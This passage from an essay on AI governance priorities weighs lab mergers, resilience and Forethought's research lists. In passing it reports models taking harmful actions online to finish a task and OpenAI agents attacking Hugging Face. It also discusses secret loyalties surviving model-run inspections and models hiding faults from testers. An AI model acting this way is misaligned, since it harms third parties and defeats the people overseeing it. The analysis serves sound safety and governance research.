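- with a single project under one leader, with risks of 5% and 12%, 0.95 × 0.88 = 83.6%;
- with a single project under shared control, with risks of 5% and 7%, 0.95 × 0.93 = 88.4%.

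Merging the companies is better than letting them race only if it keeps the risk of a human seizure of power below about 9%. If a foreign rival responds to the merger by speeding up, so that the risk of AI takeover falls only to 8%, the chance of avoiding both outcomes under shared control is 0.92 × 0.93 = 85.6%, which is worse than leaving the companies alone. The government would therefore need to work out who will control the project and how rivals will react before it merges the companies.

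People could take either side of this dispute whether they care about the present or the long run. Fewer dangerous agents and more competition are both good for people now, and aligned AI and divided power are both good for later generations.

### If AI is a normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan would object to the assumption that there is a superintelligence to race towards. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that even rapid progress in AI methods changes society slowly, because people have to turn methods into products and then reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign whole buildings. They expect AI's most serious risks to resemble those of earlier technologies, including inequality, surveillance, concentrated power and damage to democracy. They consider catastrophic misalignment much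 more speculative.

They therefore favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with unpredictable shocks. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they would rely on better email filters, because a request for a polite message doesn't show whether the sender is a thief. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, because this concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on the same few systems. If AI is a normal technology, such restrictions would worsen the problems they worry about.

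Kapoor and Narayanan's view changes the calculation for the single project. Under shared control, and without a foreign response, merging gains about 2 percentage points if AI is as dangerous as the example assumes. Suppose that if AI is normal, merging does harm equivalent to losing 1 percentage point, because it raises prices and creates a single point of failure. The government should then merge the companies only if it thinks the chance that AI is normal is below about two-thirds. Kapoor and Narayanan distrust such probabilities, which is another reason they prefer measures that would help under many different forecasts.

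Like piecemeal reform, resilience works best when people can correct their mistakes. A bank that loses money to AI-assisted fraud can improve its checks, but legislators may not get that chance after a coup. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI will cause a series of recoverable harms or a single event that is hard to reverse. This summer's incidents don't settle the question. Anthropic attributes its own incidents partly to poor operational security, which supports those who think ordinary precautions would prevent most of the harm. But it also found that its models were willing to take harmful actions on the real internet to complete a narrow task, a problem that email filters don't address.

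### Looking for common ground

In "Beyond Near- and Long-Term" (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the usual division between near-term and long-term work combines several disagreements. People may differ over whether to study present or future AI capabilities, whether to focus on immediate or lasting effects, and how certain or extreme a harm must be to deserve attention. Police use of face recognition, for example, involves an existing capability but might help to entrench a government for generations, so a researcher who studies it could belong to either side.

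In "Bridging the gap" (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a practical response based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. A civil liberties lawyer might back limits on face recognition to protect protesters next year, while a longtermist might back them to make a permanent dictatorship harder to establish. They don't need to agree on the value of future generations.

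Such agreements are easiest to reach while the measure is vague. Both sides might support independent audits of AI systems, but if the auditors have time for only one test, they must choose between testing for discrimination in lending and testing whether a system can escape a secure computer. The two sides can still work together to get the auditors legal powers, which both need first.

### What a researcher gives up

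People who work on present problems find out sooner when they are wrong. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month to check them, and found faults in more than 10% of them. Nobody can check a clause in a treaty on distant galaxies this way. Visible results also build credibility, since a legislator is more likely to listen to a researcher whose last warning proved correct.

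Credibility takes time to build, though, and some decisions will be made before then. Suppose a researcher wants legislators to protect their constitution against AI-assisted coups. If she approaches them now, there is a 10% chance that they will take her advice. If she first spends two years fixing failures of today's AI agents, the chance rises to 30%, provided they haven't already voted. Let *s* be the probability that the decision is still open after those two years. Starting with the agents gives her a 0.3*s* chance of influencing it, which is better than 10% if *s* is above one third. Because fixing the agents is also useful in itself, she might accept a somewhat lower *s*. But if the vote is due in 18 months, *s* is close to zero, and she has to do the constitutional work now to have a chance of influencing the vote.

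Credibility can also come from work that seemed remote when it began. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, developed methods for controlling AI systems that might work against their owners. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the attack. Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood, mentions the investigation when describing its new grant of more than $70 million to the group. This is only one success, and funders have good reason to mention their successes, but it shows that people who prepare for future problems can help with current ones.

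For the field as a whole, the relative sizes of the two groups are a reason to keep some people on structural questions. If about 50 people study what happens after AGI and about 1,100 work on AI safety, moving ten from the first group to the second would shrink the first by a fifth and grow the second by less than 1%. That would be a bad trade if the ten were doing useful work, but there is so little feedback that it may be years before anyone can tell whether they were.

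## Which questions are worth working on now?

The 50 or so people who study the world after AGI still have to choose particular questions, and they can use four checks drawn from the arguments about deferral. Does the problem arrive before AI can help with it? Does a chance to influence it close early? Would work now make AI's help better, or bring it sooner? How likely is later work to replace today's work? The first three checks come from MacAskill and Moorhouse, and the last comes from Ord's discount. All four work better for single questions than for whole subjects, since parts of the same subject may have very different deadlines.

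### Concentration of power

An AI-enabled coup could happen before there is any AI that might help to prevent it, and it might be impossible to reverse. "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three dangers, which MacAskill summarises in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. A leader could have AI systems that obey him personally instead of an institution. Somebody could plant a secret loyalty in a system that seems to serve everyone. Or a small group could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

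Secret loyalties are a particularly good subject for research now. If a company uses its current model to help inspect the next one, a disloyal model can let a disloyal successor through. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest inspection misses a planted loyalty 20% of the time and one run by a disloyal model misses it 80% of the time. If every inspection is honest, the loyalty has a 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, chance of surviving four generations of models. If disloyal models run every inspection after the first, the chance is 0.2 × 0.8³, or about 10%. Companies therefore need a reliable method before they rely on models as inspectors. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026), a list of eight projects, includes a test of whether secretly loyal models could sabotage such inspections.

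Forethought also wants a rule requiring companies to demonstrate that their most advanced models have no hidden goals. The new US Congress, which sits from January 2027, could take up Amodei's proposals on testing and auditing. Anyone who wants Congress to require a check for hidden loyalties has perhaps a few months to work out how an auditor would do one.

Other decisions are urgent because factories take years to build. MacAskill expects chips to limit AI progress early in an intelligence explosion, which would give Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan considerable bargaining power. More democracies could gain bargaining power too by building plants for the most advanced chips, although this might also contribute to an arms race. A government that wants a plant working when the intelligence explosion begins has to decide to build it before superintelligent advice is available.

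Defences against coups that would need much stronger AI can mostly wait, as can the details of how to share wealth once human labour is worth little. A reader of *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill's short summary of his priorities, pointed to a proposal for public funds that would own shares in AI infrastructure and pay citizens dividends. The size of the dividend can be decided later, but the principle may be easier to agree on before anyone knows whose shares will be worth trillions.

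### The character of AI systems

An AI system's character is the set of traits its developer tries to give it, such as honesty or a readiness to refuse certain orders. Independent testing of AI character comes first among Forethought's eight projects. The topic does especially well on the third check because politicians will probably take advice from these systems during the transition.

MacAskill distinguishes three main approaches to making AI safe. A value-aligned system aims to do good. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. Control means preventing the system from doing serious harm even if it tries, for example by having other AI systems watch it and report to people. These approaches can conflict, since a perfectly corrigible system would let a general retrain it to help with his coup. A system that acted only on its own values might refuse him, but it might also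 refuse people trying to fix a real fault.

MacAskill would like AI systems to be unsure about morality and to want whatever is actually right. He argues that a system with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning might correct itself, whereas one with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them. But he doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want predictable products that don't say anything controversial. The ultimate values of a superintelligence are therefore a poor subject for most researchers now. Better questions are when a model should refuse to help with a power grab that breaks no law, or whether it should obey the laws of an illegitimate government.

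Some of these questions need experiments. Forethought wants to know what happens when every model follows the same rule, which is hard to guess by thinking about a single conversation. Suppose models report a user whenever they suspect a serious crime, and this produces one false report in 10,000 conversations. With a billion conversations a day, the police would receive 100,000 false reports each day.

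Companies set the character of each new model, so there is nearly always a decision coming up soon. Anthropic, for example, has put off training its next model until January. But work that informs one of these decisions can soon be superseded, because the company can rewrite its rules for the following model. An answer that applies to many generations of models, such as a workable test for an illegitimate order, will last longer than advice on how this year's chatbot should talk about elections.

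### Tools for public reasoning

In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. This is encouraging, but AI can probably also persuade people of false beliefs.

Forethought suggests building a tool that collects a public figure's past claims, predictions and promises, compares them with what happened, and publishes a reliability score. It expects most of the benefit to come from people being more careful when they know someone will check their claims. It also proposes an AI "chief of staff" that manages a person's work and life and steers that person towards what they would want on reflection. Its designer would need to be trustworthy, since the same product could steer people towards other ends. In March 2026, Forethought expected such assistants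 to be widespread within a year or two, so people who want to influence their design have until about 2028.

Ordinary companies will probably build many of these tools anyway, and later versions will be better. Researchers should concentrate on what companies have little reason to supply, such as an independent agency that rates models on whether they improve their users' judgement.

More research on voting systems would be a poor use of time. Scholars have known for decades of better methods than giving each voter a single choice, such as letting voters mark every candidate they approve of. But according to MacAskill, no major institution has adopted what the research recommends to any significant degree, because changing the method changes who has power. Having AI write many more papers wouldn't remove that obstacle. New institutions are the exception, since nobody holds power in them yet.

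On the third check, the most promising project is automating strategic research like Forethought's. The group thinks people could make AI good at this research three to six months sooner than otherwise. At 100 times today's research capacity, three months of work would equal 25 years at the present rate. The extra work matters only if somebody makes an important decision in those months. Preparations would include securing access to computing power and being ready to spend well over $100 million on it.

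Spending more money may not be enough to get good strategic work from AI. In Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, James Tillman (2026) notes that some models improve with extra computing on a task only up to the amount they used in training, while others keep improving far beyond it. He thinks this further improvement is easier to achieve where a system can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics or hacking. If he is right, spending $100 million might produce superb proofs but only mediocre strategy. Forethought already expects good strategic judgement to be expensive to train, because correct answers are hard to establish and good examples are rare. It mentions one collection of conceptual arguments rated by thoughtful people, but thinks useful training would need dozens of times more ratings. Collecting these ratings takes people a long time, but they can start now.

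### Digital minds

MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they can copy themselves quickly and live in many more places than humans can. Early decisions about how to treat them could become lasting laws or habits, especially if people grow used to owning AI systems and profiting from their work. He thinks AI agents may soon get some legal rights, because letting them make contracts, as corporations do, could be economically useful.

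MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that any digital minds that can feel should, at a minimum, be able to express their interests accurately, refuse a task for good reasons and say that they want to leave their situation. A right to leave would have to cover copies too, or an owner could reload an earlier version that hadn't yet objected. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work now is to research which rights would be desirable and under what conditions.

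In *Which questions can’t we punt?*, Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues would keep only part of this programme. They assume that large numbers of digital beings with moral standing won't exist in the very near term. Given that, they think it is worth asking when such beings might appear, which early decisions would be hard to reverse, what the public is likely to believe, and what the morally important unit would be, such as a model or a single running copy. They would postpone the question of exactly how companies should respond when a model describes its own feelings.

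It is urgent to preserve the value of AI models' reports about their own experiences as evidence, though deciding how to respond to them can perhaps wait. Companies may train models to deny having experiences regardless of the truth, or to claim feelings because customers like it. Either would make the models' statements about themselves worthless to later investigators, even with the help of very capable AI systems. Each company makes a decision about this whenever it trains a model. A law on digital rights has no comparable deadline, which weakens the case for drafting one now.

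### Space governance

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect states to settle the rights to asteroid mining fairly soon, so that question is more urgent than how to share out galaxies. They fear that a country with a temporary technological lead will claim resources and keep them. Russia increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it still benefits from that land.

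They propose rules that would take effect only later, such as when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such a rule easily because it would require nothing of them for now. But if the space economy then doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same size, it would overtake Earth's in less than seven years, or in less than seven months if it doubled every month. The rule is therefore useful only if the institution that enforces it already exists when the threshold is reached.

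In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast that states would probably make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. This is the nearest thing to a deadline, but it is a weak basis for a research programme. A few months later, MacAskill complained that the relevant parties don't seriously discuss rapid expansion into space. Forethought's 2026 list gives no date for a treaty, and its argument that the present is unusually influential relies on falling launch costs. Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, reported much the same claim in 2022, in a summary of the legal scholar Chase Hamilton's case for treating existential risk as a central concern of space law. Since the opportunity has seemed urgent for four years, it may stay open for a while yet.

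A better deadline may be when SpaceX's Starship rocket enters service. In a November 2026 podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and whether the country could then shut its rivals out of space. They also discussed whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but refrain from using it. According to Forethought's notes on the episode, this could affect a bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens. If the 99% figure is roughly right, the United States will have less reason to accept limits as Starship enters service, regardless of the treaty calendar. So far the two governments' agreements on AI have been much narrower, such as the channel for reporting incidents.

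The timely questions are therefore about the next few years, such as whether data centres in orbit would escape the AI laws of their home country, and whether a permissive rule for mining an asteroid would also let one company take most of the Solar System. Rules for dividing other star systems or meeting aliens can wait. Forethought has sensibly kept its own spending small. It funded three scholars for six months, partly to find out whether space will matter early enough to justify more work.

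### The alignment of superintelligence

Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues would postpone only two kinds of research on the problem that many people in the field consider the most important: research on a superintelligence arriving in a world much like today's, and research on agents whose intelligence grows without limit. They expect small transformations to come before big ones, so weaker systems should arrive first and help with the problem.

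This leaves a lot of alignment work to do now. Researchers need to know whether AI could seek power before it is superintelligent, and how to make early systems reliable enough to trust with research on later ones. They also need to understand selection, meaning which kinds of system survive testing, competition and customers' choices. For example, if companies discard every model that openly misbehaves, they may keep both honest models and ones that hide their faults well.

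Someone has to decide whether to trust each new model with research on more capable ones. At Anthropic, for example, this decision comes at the end of a 14-day wait. A good test for making it would be useful immediately.

The case for postponing the rest depends on gradual progress. If superintelligence appeared suddenly, researchers would have to finish the work on aligning it before they had much help from AI. Someone who gives this a 20% chance, and expects overwhelming help otherwise, should still give such work about a fifth of the value it would have if sudden arrival were certain. Given the stakes, that could easily put it ahead of most other subjects. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues accept that direct work on strong superintelligence could be reasonable on some worldviews.

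### Two subjects that mostly fail the checks

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced nanotechnology to arrive late in the period of rapid technological progress, so they would build only a little basic expertise now and leave other work on it until then. Advanced nanotechnology would build objects by guiding individual reactive molecules into place. Living cells do something similar when they make proteins, so at least some forms of it are possible. It could produce medicines and computer chips, but also artificial organisms against which people have little natural defence.

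Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that have no contact and can't influence each other. Suppose two people who reason alike sit in separate rooms, and each can give up 1 unit so that the other gets 3. If their decisions match with probability *c*, someone who helps can expect 3*c* − 1 units, and someone who refuses can expect 3(1 − *c*). Helping looks better when *c* is above two thirds. Philosophers who count only what a choice causes reject the argument, because neither person's decision changes the other's. Supporters extend this reasoning to civilisations too distant for anyone to meet.

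Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues think it could be worth clarifying the concept and looking for cases where it matters early, but they doubt that more detailed arguments will affect what people do in the next few years. Since the work requires only thought and no government is waiting for the answer, there is little need to start early.

The table applies the checks to all eight subjects. The entries are judgements, and someone with a different view of AI progress would change several of them.

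| Subject | Arises before AI can help? | Chance closes early? | Improves AI's help? | Will later work replace it? | Work on now | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Yes | Yes | A little | Unlikely for early coups | Detecting secret loyalties | Coups that need far stronger AI |
| AI character | Yes | Partly | Yes | Often, as models change | When to refuse a powerful user | A superintelligence's ultimate values |
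| Public reasoning | Yes | Partly | Yes | Probably, for ordinary products | Examples of good judgement | Further voting theory |
| Digital minds | Perhaps | Perhaps | A little | Probably, for detailed law | Preserving evidence of experience | A full code of rights |
| Space governance | Only near Earth | Perhaps | No | Almost certainly, for galaxies | How mining rules would scale up | Dividing galaxies |
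| Superintelligence alignment | If it arrives suddenly | If it arrives suddenly | Yes | Probably, if progress is gradual | When to trust a model with research | Agents of unlimited intelligence |
| Nanotechnology | Probably not | No | No | Very likely | Keeping a few experts | Detailed rules |
| Acausal trade | Probably not | Probably not | A little | Very likely | Basic concepts | Detailed arguments |

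### How the published lists differ

Four published lists cover most of this topic, but each lists a different kind of thing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges, *How to Make the Future Better* lists ways to improve a future in which people survive, *Which questions can't we punt?* lists research questions, and *Concrete projects* lists things somebody could set up.

| Subject | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) | *How to Make the Future Better* (August 2025) | *Which questions can’t we punt?* (2026) | *Concrete projects* (March 2026) |
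|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Prepare now | Prepare now | Early dangers only | Third of eight |
| AI character | Prepare now | Prepare now | Near-term behaviour | First |
| Public reasoning | Prepare now | Prepare now | A priority | Second, fifth and sixth |
| Digital minds | Prepare now | Prepare now | Postpone by default | No separate project |
| Space governance | Prepare now | Prepare now | Postpone by default | Seventh, with doubts |
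| Superintelligence alignment | A major challenge, covered elsewhere | Mainly AI's values | Postpone by default | No separate project |

Forethought may still think a subject is important if it has no entry in the last column. Lists of projects tend to favour work that an organisation can begin at once, and testing today's models for honesty is much easier to organise than working out what a digital mind is. However, the group's publications suggest a similar emphasis. The EA Forum's *Forethought* page lists 14 posts from 2026 under the group's name. Judging by their titles, five are about how AI systems should behave and four are about tools for reasoning, advice or coordination. None of the titles mentions space or digital minds, although the group has worked on space elsewhere.

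The dispute over space and digital minds is largely about the burden of proof. The 2025 texts treat an important and neglected subject as worth preparing for if there is a plausible chance to influence it that may not last. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues presume that questions about such a subject can wait, then look for exceptions. Their exceptions include work on concepts and coalitions and some work on timing, so the two sides would agree about many individual projects.

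They still disagree about how long early choices last. Suppose a year's work raises the chance of a good clause in a space treaty by one percentage point. If the clause has a 10% chance of still being binding during an intelligence explosion, the work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. If the clause has only a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, the gain is 100 times smaller. Nobody has good evidence for either figure. MacAskill also expects politicians to take interstellar settlement seriously only deep into an intelligence explosion, perhaps a few years before settlement begins. That seems to favour waiting for AI advice on everything except the precedents.

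MacAskill wants early debate about the economic and political rights of digital minds, as well as their suffering. He thinks public interest will grow as AI systems become more human-like, and that people who understand how such rights affect the risk of AI takeover should be ready to lead the discussion. This is a good argument for having a few well-prepared people, but a weaker one for writing a detailed legal code for beings whose nature nobody yet understands.

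A sharper disagreement concerns deals with AI systems, which Forethought ranks fourth. A company might offer a misaligned model money or computing power in return for admitting its misalignment and helping to fix it. Forethought wants an independent broker that never lies to AI systems and publicly keeps small promises, so that the systems have reason to believe larger ones. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues don't expect deals that matter for safety during the early period. But a reputation takes time to earn, so it makes sense to start modestly now even if the first important deal is several years away. Research into exactly which preferences would make a model accept a deal can wait.

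### Are these just one group's opinions?

All four lists come from people at or close to Forethought. MacAskill wrote one and co-wrote another, and Hadshar, a co-author of the 2026 essay, has also worked with him on the governance of AGI. The lists' errors are probably correlated, so their agreement about AI character is weaker evidence than it seems. *Concrete projects* says that colleagues disagree somewhat about its ranking, and MacAskill warned that many of his ideas might be misguided or even harmful.

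One commenter on *Concrete projects* compared the lists to talk of the second coming. A reader of MacAskill's summary, by contrast, remarked that support for peace, democracy and good governance brought longtermists closer to ordinary morality. The reader found this reassuring but slightly suspicious, since it is convenient when an unusual theory recommends what most people already like. Another replied that people agree much more about what to avoid than about what a good future contains.

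Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues offer a partial remedy by encouraging readers to make their own lists. In one prompt, they ask people to imagine that an intelligence explosion has gone badly wrong after a year, and to say what they wish they had understood earlier. Before showing its own answers, Forethought could put this prompt to trade unionists, army officers, and researchers who expect AI to be a normal technology. If several unconnected groups named secret loyalties, that would be real evidence that the topic matters. The absence of acausal trade from their answers would be only weak evidence against it, because most of them would never have heard of it.

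### If AGI is decades away

MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but accept that AI may be no more important than the personal computer or the internet. They compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. The comparison works for cheap measures. If a project costs 1 unit and would be worth 20 during an explosion, a 5% chance of one is enough to justify it, even if the project is otherwise useless. The comparison works less well for slowing AI or limiting chip building, which would be expensive if the danger never came.

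Much of the work on concentrated power is still worth doing without superintelligence. Governments can already use AI for surveillance, armies are buying autonomous weapons, and elected leaders can weaken courts without advanced AI. Tests of AI character are also still worth working on, because vast numbers of people already rely on these systems. The same is true of fact-checking and forecasting tools, though speeding up automated strategic research becomes less urgent.

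If AGI arrived in 2060, a space agreement signed in 2027 could still apply, provided it lasted as long as the previous one. Its rules for orbits and asteroids would also be useful in the meantime, while plans for other galaxies would not be urgent. Evidence about digital minds would still be worth preserving, but detailed rights could wait for decades of better science. Most work on bargaining with misaligned models would not be worth doing now, nor would direct work on aligning a superintelligence, except for developing basic concepts that take a long time to work out.

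If AGI is far off, there is also one less reason to defer. If AI can't do good strategic research until 2060, people will have to do the research for a law on coups in 2032 or a mining treaty in 2040 without its help.
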